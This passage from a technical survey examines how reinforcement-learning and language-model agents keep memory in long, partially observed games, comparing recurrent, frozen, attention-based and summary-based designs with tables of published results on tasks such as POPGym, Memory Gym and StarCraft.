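where x_t is the current input, v is a learned function, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. Entries of C_t lie between 0, which erases, and 2, which doubles. At each step the network picks θ_t at random from 128 learned lists. Le and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the product of many such factors then averages 1.

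A typical memory can shrink even when the average is 1. Suppose each step multiplies an entry by either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability. After 50 multiplications by each number, less than a millionth of the entry is left. The average stays at 1 because rare entries grow enormously. Le and colleagues found that SHM's memories shrank over 100 steps, but more slowly than in the other versions that learned what to erase. They acknowledge that stability is not guaranteed.

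In Visual Match, the agent has to recall a color after collecting apples. SHM solved the task perfectly with apple phases of 250 and 500 steps, while FFM, the next best, succeeded in 77% and 25% of trials. In a shorter run, C_t was close to 0 for some memory entries during the apple phase and about 1 or higher for the entries that seemed to hold the color.

The table gives average scores from the most memory-intensive POPGym tasks, on a scale from −100 to 100.

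| Task | GRU | FFM | SHM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencode (easy) | −38 | −33 | 50 |
| Repeat Previous (easy) | 100 | 98 | 89 |
| Repeat Previous (medium) | −35 | −24 | 48 |
| Concentration (easy) | −11 | 11 | −2 |
| Concentration (hard) | −84 | −88 | −83 |
| Average of all 12 versions | −28 | −24 | −5 |

About two-thirds of SHM's lead over FFM comes from Autoencode (easy) and Repeat Previous (medium). No network did well on the hard versions, and each score comes from only three training runs. A network that can erase selectively must still learn when to do so, and SHM's ability to erase did not carry over to the random version of the Endless T-Maze.

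### Random memories that training never changes

All these designs are based on the assumption that the recurrent part of the network needs careful design or training. In October 2026, Wang, He and Jin tested how well agents do without either. They gave GRUs and LRUs random recurrent weights and froze those weights, so that training changed only the input layer, the action rule, and a "mixer" after each recurrent unit that recombines the unit's outputs. For games shown as images, training also changed the network that processed the screen.

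Freezing reduced trainable parameters by 47% to 70%, depending on the network and the learning algorithm. Recall of a yes-or-no cue suffered little. The frozen GRU matched the trained one, and the frozen LRU answered perfectly at delays of up to 256 steps, compared with 512 for the trained one.

The table compares average scores on broader sets of tasks. In the robot tasks, simulated bodies had to move without observing either their positions or their velocities.

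| Tasks | LRU trained | LRU frozen | GRU trained | GRU frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPGym (18 versions) | 0.458 | 0.464 | 0.435 | 0.386 |
| POPGym Arcade (4 games) | 0.624 | 0.694 | 0.676 | 0.643 |
| Robot control (7 settings) | 832 | 792 | 843 | 773 |

An agent without memory averaged about 0 on the POPGym tasks, so the frozen networks were contributing real memory. The averages hide some large losses, though:

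| Task | Network | Trained | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat First (medium) | GRU | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Repeat Previous (hard) | LRU | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Stateless CartPole (hard) | GRU | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Ball in cup, velocity only | GRU | 970 | 677 |
| Running cheetah, position only | GRU | 900 | 680 |

In the ball-in-cup task, the frozen GRU's scores varied widely across its ten training runs. The published average and spread match what seven successful runs and three complete failures would produce. If that is what happened, the frozen memory was good enough for the task, but training did not always teach the agent to use it.

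Some of the differences may come from the training settings. In POPGym Arcade, the frozen networks started with a learning rate six times that of the trained ones, which could explain part of the frozen LRU's lead. Because of software bugs, Wang, He and Jin left out four POPGym tasks, including Autoencode and Concentration, two of the most demanding memory tasks.

### Storage or readout?

If random weights preserve enough information for most of these tasks, the agent's success depends more on turning its state into good actions than on storing information. When Wang, He and Jin also froze the mixers, the LRU's average on POPGym fell from 0.464 to 0.392 and the GRU's from 0.386 to 0.341. These drops support this view, as do FFM's good results with untrained decay rates.

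Training the recurrent weights can even make performance worse. ParalESN, another fixed random network, scored 0.60 on the medium version of Repeat Previous with its recurrent weights frozen, but −0.14 when they were trained. The trained version could in principle have kept its starting weights, so its low score was due to training rather than a lack of capacity.

A frozen memory still receives its input through a trained layer, which helps determine what enters the memory and, in a GRU, can also affect how far the gates open. The experiment therefore shows that agents often don't need to learn how to retain information, but they may still need to learn what to store. The error signal must also pass back through the frozen network to reach the input layer, so it can fade on the way. At the longest delays, training the memory did improve storage, doubling the LRU's reach from 256 to 512 steps.

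Counting may be harder for a frozen memory. Wang, He and Jin cite a 2023 study by Mochizuki-Freeman, Maini and Tiganj in which agents with frozen recurrent networks failed at three tasks that involved counting or accumulating evidence. A decaying memory makes counting difficult because older events weigh less. If a unit keeps 99% of its content per step and each enemy tank adds 1 when it is seen, two tanks seen 69 steps ago leave a total of about 1, the same as one tank seen now. Training can solve this by making a unit decay very little. With frozen weights, the readout has to compare units that decay at different rates to work out both how many tanks there were and how long ago they were seen.

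The newer results do not settle whether frozen networks can count. Count Recall was among the POPGym tasks left out because of bugs. In the Arcade version, all four networks scored between 0.26 and 0.31, so the frozen networks did about as well as the trained ones, but none did well. The 2023 study also used a different learning algorithm, which could explain some of its failures.

### A fixed state still has to choose

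No update rule lets a fixed-size state keep everything. To read one stored observation cleanly from SHM's matrix, the network needs a query that matches that observation's key and gives zero for every other key. A 128-by-128 matrix can hold at most 128 independent keys, but a five-minute game at 7.5 observations a second produces 2,250 observations. If the network stores them all at similar strength, they interfere with one another.

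The network can leave some observations out of memory or erase them later. Le and colleagues point out that leaving them out is risky, because an observation that looks useless now may matter later. Erasing carries the same risk. In Visual Match, training can teach a reliable rule for what to keep, because the color always matters later and the apples never do. A glimpsed building in StarCraft matters in only some games, so the network can only base its choice on how often similar sightings mattered in training.

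## Does it help to let the agent look back at its past?

A recurrent network has to select what to keep when a sighting occurs. An agent can postpone much of that selection by storing its past observations and searching them whenever it has to act. It usually searches them with attention, the mechanism Transformers are built on. When the first enemy aircraft appears, the agent can search for earlier observations that explain it, and its glimpse of the enemy building four minutes earlier may still be stored.

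### How attention reads the past

For every stored step i, the network computes a key k_i, which it uses for matching, and a value v_i, which holds the content to retrieve. From the current situation it computes a query q. All three are lists of numbers, and d is the length of the query and of each key. The network then calculates

s_i = q · k_i / √d

w_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

m = Σ_i w_i v_i

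The score s_i is high when the key of step i matches the query. The second line turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the third uses these weights to combine the values into m. The action rule then uses m.

A glimpse from 650 steps ago reaches the decision through this one weighted sum, whereas an LSTM has to carry it through 650 updates, each of which can shrink or disturb it. During training, the error signal can also travel back through the weighted sum without passing through all those updates.

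But an agent can store the sighting and still fail to retrieve it cleanly, because the weight is divided among all the stored steps. Suppose the right step scores 5 points higher than all the others, which score the same. Among 128 steps, it gets 54% of the weight. Among 2,250 steps, or five minutes of play at 7.5 observations a second, it gets only 6%, and the rest of m comes from irrelevant moments. To get half the weight there, it would need a lead of 7.7 points.

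### What looking back costs

A recurrent network does the same amount of work at every step, while attention over the whole past takes more work with each stored step. Over a 15-minute game of 6,750 steps, a single attention layer makes about 23 million comparisons.

Storage grows too, so engineers usually limit attention to a window of recent steps. An observation that leaves the window becomes unavailable all at once, however important it is, whereas a recurrent state loses it gradually.

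Transformer-XL, a design from language modelling, softens this edge. Each layer keeps the results that the layer below it computed at earlier steps, and those results already contain information from steps before them. With N layers and a window of L steps, information can travel at most

N × (L − 1) + 1

steps. Beyond the first window, however, it no longer arrives in one jump, because each layer has to pass it on to the next. Training also treats the stored results as fixed. A later loss can therefore teach the network how to read an old result, but not how it should have processed the observation at the time.

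### Making Transformers work for agents

By 2019, transformers had greatly improved language processing, but they were hard to train from reward. Parisotto, Song and colleagues tested them on DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in first-person 3D worlds, in *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning* (2019). A score of 0 matches random play and 100 matches human play.

| Network | Parameters | Score |
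|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 9 million | 99.3 |
| Transformer-XL | 29 million | 5.0 |
| Transformer-XL, reordered | 29 million | 107.0 |
| GTrXL, smaller version | 22 million | 111.5 |
| GTrXL | 66 million | 117.6 |

The plain Transformer-XL learned almost nothing. Parisotto and colleagues suspected that an agent has to learn to react to what it sees before memory can help it. They moved a normalization step so that the current observation could pass through all the layers unchanged. GTrXL, the gated version, also replaces the simple addition at the end of each stage of a layer with

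output = (1 − z) · x + z · y

Here x is that stage's input, and y is a candidate that combines x with the stage's result, such as what attention retrieved. The gate z starts low, so early in training the agent acts mostly on the present.

GTrXL's advantage over the LSTM was largest on the tasks that depend on memory. Some of that advantage may come from size, since even the smaller GTrXL had more than twice as many parameters as the LSTM. The network had 12 layers, each storing 512 steps of 256 numbers, or about 1.6 million numbers in total, compared with 8,192 in the recurrent state of OpenAI Five's LSTM.

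At OpenAI Five's rate of play, one layer's window would cover about a minute, and passing information through all 12 layers could in principle extend that to almost 14 minutes. But gating did not make training reliable in every environment, and GTrXL did little better than guessing in the Endless T-Maze, even with a single corridor.

### Searching summaries first

People who want to recall an event usually find the right occasion first and then the details. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards mental time travel*, built a memory on this principle, called Hierarchical Chunk Attention Memory (HCAM). It cuts the past into N chunks of C steps and stores each chunk in full, along with a summary that averages its steps. To recall something, the network

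1. scores all the summaries against the current query,
2. picks the k chunks with the highest scores,
3. applies ordinary attention within each of those chunks, and
4. adds up the results, weighted by the chunks' scores.

This takes roughly N + kC comparisons instead of N × C. For 2,250 steps in chunks of 30, with four chunks selected, that is 195 comparisons instead of 2,250. The weight is also divided among fewer steps, because those in the other chunks are excluded.

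In one test, the agent watched up to eight dancers perform in turn and then had to go to the one that had danced a particular pattern. Each dance lasted 16 steps, and no single step was enough to identify it. HCAM and Transformer-XL both did well with two dances. With eight, HCAM still did well, Transformer-XL got worse, and the LSTM did little better than guessing. The whole eight-dance task fitted inside Transformer-XL's window, so it must have had trouble finding or using the right moments.

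Another test is closer to remembering a hidden threat. Objects jumped out of three boxes one at a time and went back in. The lids closed, and the agent had to turn away before it was told which object to find. HCAM learned the task even with a 30-second delay after each object. Transformer-XL stayed near chance after twice as much training, and the LSTM failed even without delays. Each of these results comes from only three training runs.

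Because no error signal passes back into HCAM's memory, the network needed another training signal to learn what to store. Lampinen and colleagues therefore also trained the agents to reconstruct each image and instruction from the network's output. Without this extra objective, the agents did not learn the tasks. Reconstruction encourages the network to preserve its inputs, whether or not the reward depends on them yet.

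Averaging the summaries could cause the agent to miss brief sightings. An enemy building visible in one step of a 30-step chunk contributes only a thirtieth of the summary, so the search may skip that chunk. Lampinen and colleagues call averaging a fairly naive method and suggest learned summaries instead. HCAM also has to store every step, which they considered feasible for up to tens of thousands of steps on 2021 hardware. Storing less would save space, but the agent might lose facts whose usefulness wasn't obvious at the time.

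### Why a GRU won the endless tasks

These results suggest that attention should beat recurrence whenever a task requires a long memory. Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Gym*, found that this depends on the task. They compared a Transformer-XL agent with a GRU agent in three games, each of which has a finite and an endless version:

- In Mortar Mayhem, the agent sees a list of movement commands and then has to carry them out in order. In the endless version, each round adds one command, shows only that command, and requires the whole list.
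- In Mystery Path, the agent follows an invisible path and has to remember where it fell off.
- In Searing Spotlights, the agent hides from moving spotlights in the dark, where it has to infer its own position from its earlier moves.

In the finite version of Mortar Mayhem, the Transformer completed all ten commands, but only when it also learned to reconstruct its observations. Without that objective, it averaged between 1.3 and 5 commands, depending on the training run, and the GRU averaged between 4.2 and 6.2. Both agents mastered Mystery Path, and the Transformer needed less experience. In Searing Spotlights, the GRU learned faster. Across the three games, the Transformer with reconstruction completed 99% of the finite tasks.

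In the endless versions, the GRU did best in all three games. The table shows how many steps a game lasted on average, with the length of a successful finite game for comparison.

| Game | Finite version | Endless, GRU | Endless, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortar Mayhem | 274 | over 3,000 | over 400 |
| Mystery Path | about 100 | over 600 | almost 400 |
| Searing Spotlights | under 50 | 691 | 240 |

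Pleines and colleagues looked for the cause in Endless Mortar Mayhem, where the gap was largest and the Transformer averaged 16 commands.

More layers, larger layers and longer windows did not bring the Transformer up to the GRU's performance. The GRU still outperformed it by a wide margin after being cut from 4.05 million parameters to 2.7 million, slightly fewer than the Transformer's 2.8 million.

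**Reach.** With three layers and a window of 256 steps, information could travel 766 steps, further than the Transformer's games usually lasted.

When the network also learned to predict the correct next position, using answers supplied by the game, it completed up to 36 commands. Keeping the learning rate higher late in training raised the average to 25. A weak learning signal had therefore kept the network from learning to hold as much as it could.

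The first layer forms its query from the current observation alone, which doesn't include the time step. Adding the time step raised the average to only 18.

**Outdated memories.** The agent stores results that its network computes, and training then changes the network. In a game longer than 512 steps, some stored results come from older versions of the network. Pleines and colleagues did not test this explanation.

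The position codes that label 2,048 points in time are closely spaced, so a network may struggle to tell them apart. Two other ways of encoding position did not clearly improve results, although one of the five runs with relative positions reached 56 commands.

Combining the higher learning rate, the time-aware query and the supplied answers gave 47 commands at best. The evidence suggests that the problem is mainly in the training, and much less in a limit on what attention can store.

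The GRU's 3,000 steps also overstate how long it kept a fact without rehearsing it. In Endless Mortar Mayhem, the agent repeats the whole list of commands in every round, and Pleines and colleagues point out that it can work out old commands from its own recent actions. The agent therefore rehearses each command regularly. An agent whose scout glimpses an enemy building doesn't rehearse that fact unless its own actions keep reflecting it.

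### Memory slots that outlast the window

An agent can also combine attention over recent steps with a small, lasting memory. *ELMUR* (Cherepanov, Kovalev and Panov, 2025; ICLR 2026) gives each layer of a Transformer its own M memory slots. The network processes the game in segments of L steps, attending to the steps so far in the current segment and to the slots. At the end of each segment, every layer writes to one of its slots.

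The layer fills empty slots first. When none are left, it chooses the slot with the oldest last write and blends in the new content:

new slot = λ · candidate + (1 − λ) · old slot

This rule is called LRU, for "least recently used", and is unrelated to the Linear Recurrent Unit. A slot counts as used only when it is written, so reading it does not protect it. Once the memory is full, each new write goes to the slot written least recently, regardless of what it contains.

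After k rewrites, a fraction (1 − λ)^k of the original content remains. Since each slot's turn comes once every M segments, half of the content is gone after

M · L · ln 2 / (−ln(1 − λ))

steps. With 20 slots, segments of 10 steps and λ = 0.1, that is about 1,300 steps, or almost three minutes of play. A recurrent cell that kept 90% of its content at every step would lose half of it in less than a second. ELMUR's slots still decay exponentially, but they change far less often. The formula is a conservative estimate, because the network computes the candidate partly from the old slot and can learn to copy a fact forward.

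In the T-maze, ELMUR attended to only 10 steps at a time and trained on three segments, yet it chose the correct turn every time in corridors of up to a million squares. The claim that it retains information for up to 100,000 times the length of its attention window is based on this result.

The result shows that ELMUR can retain one bit for a very long time in a nearly empty corridor. The cue always arrives in the first segment, while the slots are still empty, so a memory that kept its first few entries and ignored everything later would also pass. At λ = 0, ELMUR behaves this way once its slots are full, so it would never record a building that a scout found afterward. A larger λ lets in new facts but erases old ones sooner, and since λ is a fixed setting, the network can't raise it for an important sighting.

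Results on broader tasks are more modest. ELMUR had the best success rate on 21 of 23 simulated robot arm tasks from MIKASA-Robo. When it had to remember a color and touch the matching cube, it succeeded in 89% of trials with three colors, compared with 33% for touching a cube at random. With five colors, it succeeded in 19% of trials, no better than touching a cube at random. With nine, it succeeded in 23%, about twice the random rate.

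ELMUR scored a total of 10.4 on 48 POPGym tasks, against 9.0 for an LSTM trained on the same demonstrations. On the hard version of Repeat First, where the agent must report the first value in a long stream, ELMUR scored 0.99 and the LSTM −0.50. But on an easy pendulum task that hides the pendulum's velocity, the LSTM scored higher, 0.91 to 0.52. A GRU trained directly from reward scored 16.5 in total, so ELMUR's memory did not make up for the limits of imitation.

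In the three-color task, ELMUR succeeded almost every time when it had at least as many memory slots as segments, but much less often when it had fewer. It therefore works best when it hardly has to overwrite anything, which is seldom possible in a long game. Success also dropped from 100% to 43% without the rule for choosing slots, and to 45% when all layers shared one set of slots.

### Why remembering everything misleads

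Programmers can also hand-code the record, as OpenAI did when it gave its Dota 2 agent the last known position of every enemy hero. Synnaeve and colleagues trained a set of networks, the StarCraft Defogger, to infer what the fog of war hides. Their work allows a direct comparison between hand-coded records and learned prediction.

The table gives precision and recall for each method. Precision is the share of a method's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of the true facts that it predicts. For hidden units, a method has to predict the right type of unit in the right square of a coarse grid. For buildings, it only has to predict whether the enemy has each type of building anywhere.

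| Method | Hidden units: precision | Hidden units: recall | Buildings: precision | Buildings: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last seen position | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| Perfect memory | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Perfect memory plus game rules | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Learned prediction | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

"Perfect memory" never deletes an entry. It finds more hidden units than the last-seen rule, but 84% of its entries for hidden units are false. If a tank drives past three observation points, the record shows a tank at each one, and an agent that trusted it would prepare for three tanks instead of one. The record works well for buildings, because few of them move and the test ignores their location.

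The learned predictor matched perfect memory on recall of hidden units and had almost three times its precision. The predictor had learned from human games how units tend to move after they disappear.

An agent with attention over its whole history has the same problem as one with perfect memory. It stores all three sightings of the tank, and nothing in the older two marks them as outdated. The network has to learn to use the latest sighting in place of the others at retrieval, instead of overwriting the old ones in storage. To do this, it must recognize that all three show the same tank.

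Better information about the enemy did not always improve play. Synnaeve and colleagues gave their predictions to a rule-based StarCraft program that won 61% of its games when it relied on last-seen positions. When it decided what to build using predicted enemy positions five seconds ahead, it won 66%, the same as when it could see the real units through the fog. When it used the predictions to position its army instead, it still won 61%, and using full vision for positioning lowered its win rate to 57%. The program reached 72% only when it used full vision for both kinds of decision.

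The program's rules had been tuned for ordinary vision, which may explain why seeing more did not help its army. Prediction errors also made the army attack when one prediction was too low and retreat when the next was too high, losing units each time. An observer could easily mistake this for forgetting, much like AlphaStar's back-and-forth against MaNa.

### Hidden pieces in Pokémon, Stratego and chess

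Turn-based games have far fewer steps than StarCraft, so programs can keep more of the past. In competitive Pokémon, each player brings a team of six creatures, and in older versions the opponent sees them only as they enter the battle. Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, trained Transformers on records of human battles and then on battles between their own agents. The networks infer the opponent's team and habits from the battle so far, without a separate search or a hand-built list of possible teams. Playing anonymously online, the best ones ranked among the top 10% of active players. Even battles that last more than 100 turns are short enough for attention to cover much of the history.

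In Stratego, players hide the ranks of their pieces from each other. DeepNash, a program that Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues described in 2022 in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, received the last 40 moves and the public information about every piece. The recent moves show what the opponent may be planning. The public information preserves facts from earlier in the game, such as which pieces have moved and therefore cannot be a bomb or the flag. A later program, described by Sokota and colleagues (2025) in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, beat the best human players.

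In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. Obscuro, the program in Zhang and Sandholm's *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games, and application to superhuman Fog of War chess* (2025), keeps a list of the positions consistent with everything it has observed. After an opponent's move, a program of this kind extends each position by every legal move and deletes the results that contradict what it now sees. If an opponent's bishop moves out of sight, the list includes positions with the bishop on each square it could have reached. When the program sees that one of those squares is empty, it removes the positions with the bishop there.

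Such a list doesn't fade or go out of date. It also avoids the false duplicates that perfect memory produces, because each position contains the bishop only once. It doesn't show which positions are likely, since that depends on how the opponent plays, so Obscuro has to combine it with a search over both players' strategies. The method also needs exact rules and a manageable number of possibilities. Chess players move one piece at a time on 64 squares, but in StarCraft many units move at once on a far larger map, so the list would quickly become unmanageable.

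## Can an agent compress its past into a summary?

An agent can keep the last few dozen steps exactly and carry a short summary of everything earlier. The network divides the game into segments and uses attention over the steps in the current one. At the end of each segment, it combines the old summary and the segment into a new summary, then deletes the segment.

Write Z_b for the summary at the start of segment b and X_b for the observations in that segment. Then

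Z_(b+1) = U(Z_b, X_b)

where U is the part of the network that writes the summary. This has the same form as the recurrent update h_t = f(h_(t−1), o_t), with a whole segment in place of one observation. The agent is therefore still a recurrent policy, but it makes fewer and larger updates. Over 4,000 steps, an LSTM updates its state 4,000 times, while an agent with segments of 100 steps rewrites its summary 40 times. If each update preserved 99% of a stored signal, 67% would remain after 40 updates and practically nothing after 4,000.

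Each of these larger updates has to condense 100 observations at once, but later observations in the segment can influence what is kept from earlier ones. For example, if a scout glimpses an enemy building and the first aircraft appears 50 steps later in the same segment, the network processes both before updating its summary.

### Carrying memory between segments

*Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory* (ICLR 2026) describes RATE, a Transformer that learns from recorded games. RATE places the same memory tokens, which are lists of numbers, before and after each segment. Each position can read only earlier positions, so every step of the segment can use the copy at the front, while the copy at the end can gather information from the whole segment. The end copy then becomes the new memory.

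An extra component, the Memory Retention Valve, is meant to protect old content. It uses each old memory token as a query to select from the new ones. A theorem gives the fraction of the memory that is certain to survive one rewrite:

1 − √(2(1 − α/m))

Here m is the number of memory tokens, and α, which is at most 1, measures how closely the new content lines up with the old. With one token and α = 1, everything survives. With two or more tokens, the expression is zero or negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The evidence for the valve then comes from experiments.

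In one of these, an agent in a first-person game saw a red or green pillar for 45 steps and then had to collect items of the same color. Training covered only the first 90 steps of each game, but test games ran for up to 2,100. A Decision Transformer, which sees only a fixed window, lost almost half its reward in the red-pillar games once the pillar left the window. RATE's reward was the highest and held steady. Reward also held steady for two simpler Transformers that, like RATE, carried information between segments, so the valve was not essential for remembering the color.

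*Memo* (Gupta, Yadav et al., NeurIPS 2025) lets the memory grow instead. Its network adds 32 summary tokens after every 256 steps and keeps all the earlier ones. In tests, the network controlled a simulated robot that had to find one object after another in a house. Its success rate was 7.5% higher than that of a Transformer with the full history, and it used an eighth as many tokens. Both networks improved for about 10,000 steps, some 2.5 times the length of a training run, and then got worse. Discarding the oldest summaries prevented Memo's decline.

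A version with a fixed-size summary had a success rate about 5% lower. In the T-maze, it took ten times as long to reach a perfect score and never held that score for three checkpoints in a row. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the training signal having to pass back through every rewrite of a fixed-size summary.

### Recurrent Summary Memory

Wang, Xue and colleagues had more success with a fixed-size summary in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (October 2026). Their network, Recurrent Summary Memory (RSM), attends to up to 32 recent steps and carries a summary of four tokens, each with 256 numbers. Its whole state takes up 249.9 KB, including about 4 KB for the summary. A Transformer of the same width and depth that stores its full history needs 24.58 MB after 4,000 steps, so RSM uses about 1% as much.

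They trained the agents on tasks of at most 500 steps, then froze the weights and ran two of the tasks for 4,000 steps. RSM rewrote its summary 124 times in each long run, compared with 15 times in a training task. In Key-to-Door, the agent repeatedly searches a dark room of 64 squares for a hidden key and then a hidden door. In MazeRunner, it has to reach three goals in a maze with scrambled controls. The room or maze either stayed the same throughout or changed at intervals without the memory being reset. The table gives successes per 500 steps. The figures for Key-to-Door's changed rooms are averages over all the later rooms, and the rest were measured late in the run.

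| Memory | State | Doors, same room | Doors, new rooms | Goals, same maze | Goals, new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSM | 249.9 KB | 46.0 | 9.4 | 26.6 | 23.0 |
| GRU | 3.1 KB | 40.6 | 1.6 | 19.1 | 16.1 |
| Full history | 24.58 MB | 28.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Memo | 3.24 MB | 10.6 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| RSM trained without a summary | 249.9 KB | 2.9 | 1.9 | 19.2 | 17.9 |

At the training length, each of the four agents with a long-term memory had opened 27 to 30 doors, so a test of that length would not have shown these differences.

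The two growing memories seem to have failed for different reasons. When the researchers wiped Memo's memory before each new attempt at the maze, its score rose from 1.8 to 22.2 goals, so its accumulated summaries were lowering its score. Wiping the full-history Transformer's memory made no difference, so old memories alone can't explain its decline.

RSM handled change better than the others, but it still opened a door in only 34% of the new rooms. The version without a summary opened one in 72%, though it could not remember the way back. Wang, Xue and colleagues suggest that information about the old room misled RSM's search. An agent makes the same kind of mistake when it defends against an army's last known position after the army has moved.

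These tasks also require little storage. The positions of the key and the door take only 12 bits to specify, and a one-token summary did as well as a 16-token summary in Key-to-Door.

### Testing whether the agent uses its summary

A probe can show that a summary contains a fact, but not that the agent relies on it. Wang, Xue and colleagues therefore interfered with the summaries of trained agents.

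First they cleared the summary at the end of every segment and left the recent steps intact. This removed the summary's benefit in all four test tasks. In the T-maze, the agent turned the same way every time, which is right in about half of the trials.

They then transplanted summaries between tasks. In Key-to-Door, an agent given a summary from a different room was much more likely to go first to the square where that room's key had been. In a card-counting task, agents given a summary from another game answered with that game's counts until the summary was next rewritten.

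In a third test, the network kept the summary, but the part that chose actions could not read it. Performance in Key-to-Door fell to the level of the version trained without a summary, and in the counting task it fell lower still.

Together, these tests show that the summary's content changed what the agents did. The same method could help explain a lost base in StarCraft. Researchers could take an agent that had seen the enemy building and give it the summary of an agent that had not. If the first agent stopped preparing for aircraft, its defense had depended on the summary.

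### Overwriting and adding

RSM replaces its summary at each rewrite. The researchers compared this with adding the new content to the old:

overwriting: Z_(b+1) = P(W_b)

adding: Z_(b+1) = Z_b + P(W_b)

W_b is the network's output after processing the old summary and the segment, and P is a learned linear transformation. The network rescales W_b to a limited size before applying P, so no token in P(W_b) can be longer than some fixed length ν. If P(W_b) overwrites the old summary, every later summary stays within the same limit, however long the game lasts. If P(W_b) is added to the old summary, the limit after b rewrites is the starting length plus b · ν, so after 124 rewrites the summary can be far larger than any that occurred in training.

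In the maze, the added summaries kept drifting in one direction and grew to tens of times the size of the overwritten ones. The agent's score fell from 20.8 goals in the first 500 steps to 5.0 in the last 500. Wiping its memory before each attempt kept the score at about 21, so the decline came from the memory it carried forward. Early LSTMs without a forget gate failed similarly on continuous input. In Key-to-Door, adding worked almost as well as overwriting while the room stayed the same, with 45.2 doors against 46.0. In new rooms, adding reached only 1.8 doors against 9.4, no better than the version without a summary.

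The limit ν applies only to the size of the summary, so an overwritten summary can stay within the limit and still lose the one fact that matters.

### Notes in plain text

Agents built on language models face the same problem. A language model can read only a limited number of tokens (words or parts of words) at once. In a long task, many agents write notes, delete the older text and continue from the notes. The notes are then the recurrent state, which the language model updates.

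Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MemAgent*, trained models to summarize long documents as they read them. The model reads 5,000 tokens at a time, and after each part it replaces its old notes with new ones of up to 1,024 tokens. At the end, it answers a question using only the notes. A program checks the answer, and training rewards or penalizes every rewrite of the notes depending on whether the answer was better or worse than the average of several attempts. Training can therefore penalize a good rewrite because a later one dropped a fact.

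The models trained on documents of about 60,000 tokens and were tested on documents of up to 3.5 million, which take about 700 rewrites. The larger model's accuracy fell only from 80% on the shortest documents to 71% on the longest. Without reinforcement learning, the same procedure did much worse as documents got longer. Accuracy also held up when half the key information came at the beginning, where it had to survive every rewrite.

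Such results require a very low rate of loss. *AgentFold* (2025) calculates that a detail with a 1% chance of disappearing at each rewrite has a 36.6% chance of surviving 100 rewrites and a 0.66% chance of surviving 500. MemAgent's accuracy suggests a loss of less than 0.1% per rewrite. But MemAgent is given the question at every rewrite and can use it to choose which details to keep. An agent that glimpses an enemy building doesn't yet have the later question about aircraft to guide that choice.

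In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) combined note-taking with reasoning. At each turn, their model writes a passage in which it records what it has found and works out what to search for next. It then loses all earlier text except the task and the latest exchange. They trained it on tasks with two questions and tested it on tasks with up to 16. The table compares it with an ordinary model twice its size that kept its whole history.

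| Questions | Correct, MEM1 | Correct, larger model | Peak tokens, MEM1 | Peak tokens, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 640 | 1,560 |
| 8 | 1.87 | 1.55 | 801 | 4,470 |
| 16 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 1,040 | 3,840 |

The paper describes the last row as a 3.5-fold improvement with 3.7 times less memory, but MEM1 still answered only about 2 of the 16 questions. The agents had at most 20 turns, and many of the questions take more than one search, so forgetting may not be the main reason for the low score. An untrained model of MEM1's size that followed the same procedure answered 0.4 questions, so most of the gain came from training.

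Newer note-taking agents do better. *MEMENTO* (2026) first trained a small model on notes annotated with hindsight, then used reinforcement learning. The model's accuracy on questions about whole books rose from 36.9% to 67.8%, with at most 20,000 tokens in context. That nearly matched an agent about 100 times its size. The method has not been tested on other kinds of task.

### Notes and memories in long games

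*LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (Wu and Hu, 2026) describes EpicStar, a language model agent that plays StarCraft II with two kinds of memory. The agent plays through a text interface with high-level commands such as training a unit or scouting. One memory holds 4,592 moments from five games that a scripted program won. The agent retrieves the three moments most like its current situation and can reuse their actions. The other holds four recent observations, taken 24 frames apart.

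EpicStar with GPT-4 Turbo won 75% of its games against the built-in opponent at level 5 of 10. An earlier agent that summarized recent observations had won 60% with the same model. At level 6, EpicStar's best result was 30%, with GPT-4o mini. The 60% figure comes from a 2024 paper, and EpicStar played on newer maps, so the comparison is approximate.

Wu and Hu then removed parts of the agent and played 40 games at level 6 with each version. The agent won 17.5% of games without new plans based on recent observations, and 12.5% without the prompts that connect the two memories. Chance could explain much of the drop from 30%, since 30% is only 12 wins. Wu and Hu did not remove the store of past games because they said this would turn EpicStar into something like the earlier agent.

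The study provides little evidence about current models or forgotten threats. The paper is dated 2026, but its recorded runs date from January and February 2025, and the work appeared at a workshop that year. The stored games mainly teach the agent what to do in familiar situations, which a trained network usually learns in its weights. Neither memory is designed to keep track of an enemy building seen minutes earlier.

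*AgentOdyssey* (2026) tested language-model agents in long text games. Agents got further when they could see more of their recent history. Extra steps for reflection and summarizing did not help agents built on reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they act. The paper suggests that these models may already summarize as they reason.

An agent can also mistakenly delete notes it still needs. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* describes an early run of Pokémon in which Anthropic's Claude deleted all its notes on a cave because it wrongly believed it had found the way through. Later models play far better. Anthropic has showcased its Fable 5 model completing a Pokémon game from images alone, and the blogger qingze set out to replicate that run.

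But finishing a famous game is weak evidence that an agent takes good notes. In *The Brave Wanderer*, qingze attributes half of Fable 5's fluency to memorized walkthroughs. In one run, Fable 5 wrote down an item's name 141 turns before the game showed it.

### What a rewrite drops cannot be recovered

Vectors and written notes share one weakness. Imagine two games that are identical except that in one of them a scout glimpses the enemy building during segment b. Suppose the rewrite produces the same summary either way:

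U(Z_b, X_b with the glimpse) = U(Z_b, X_b without it)

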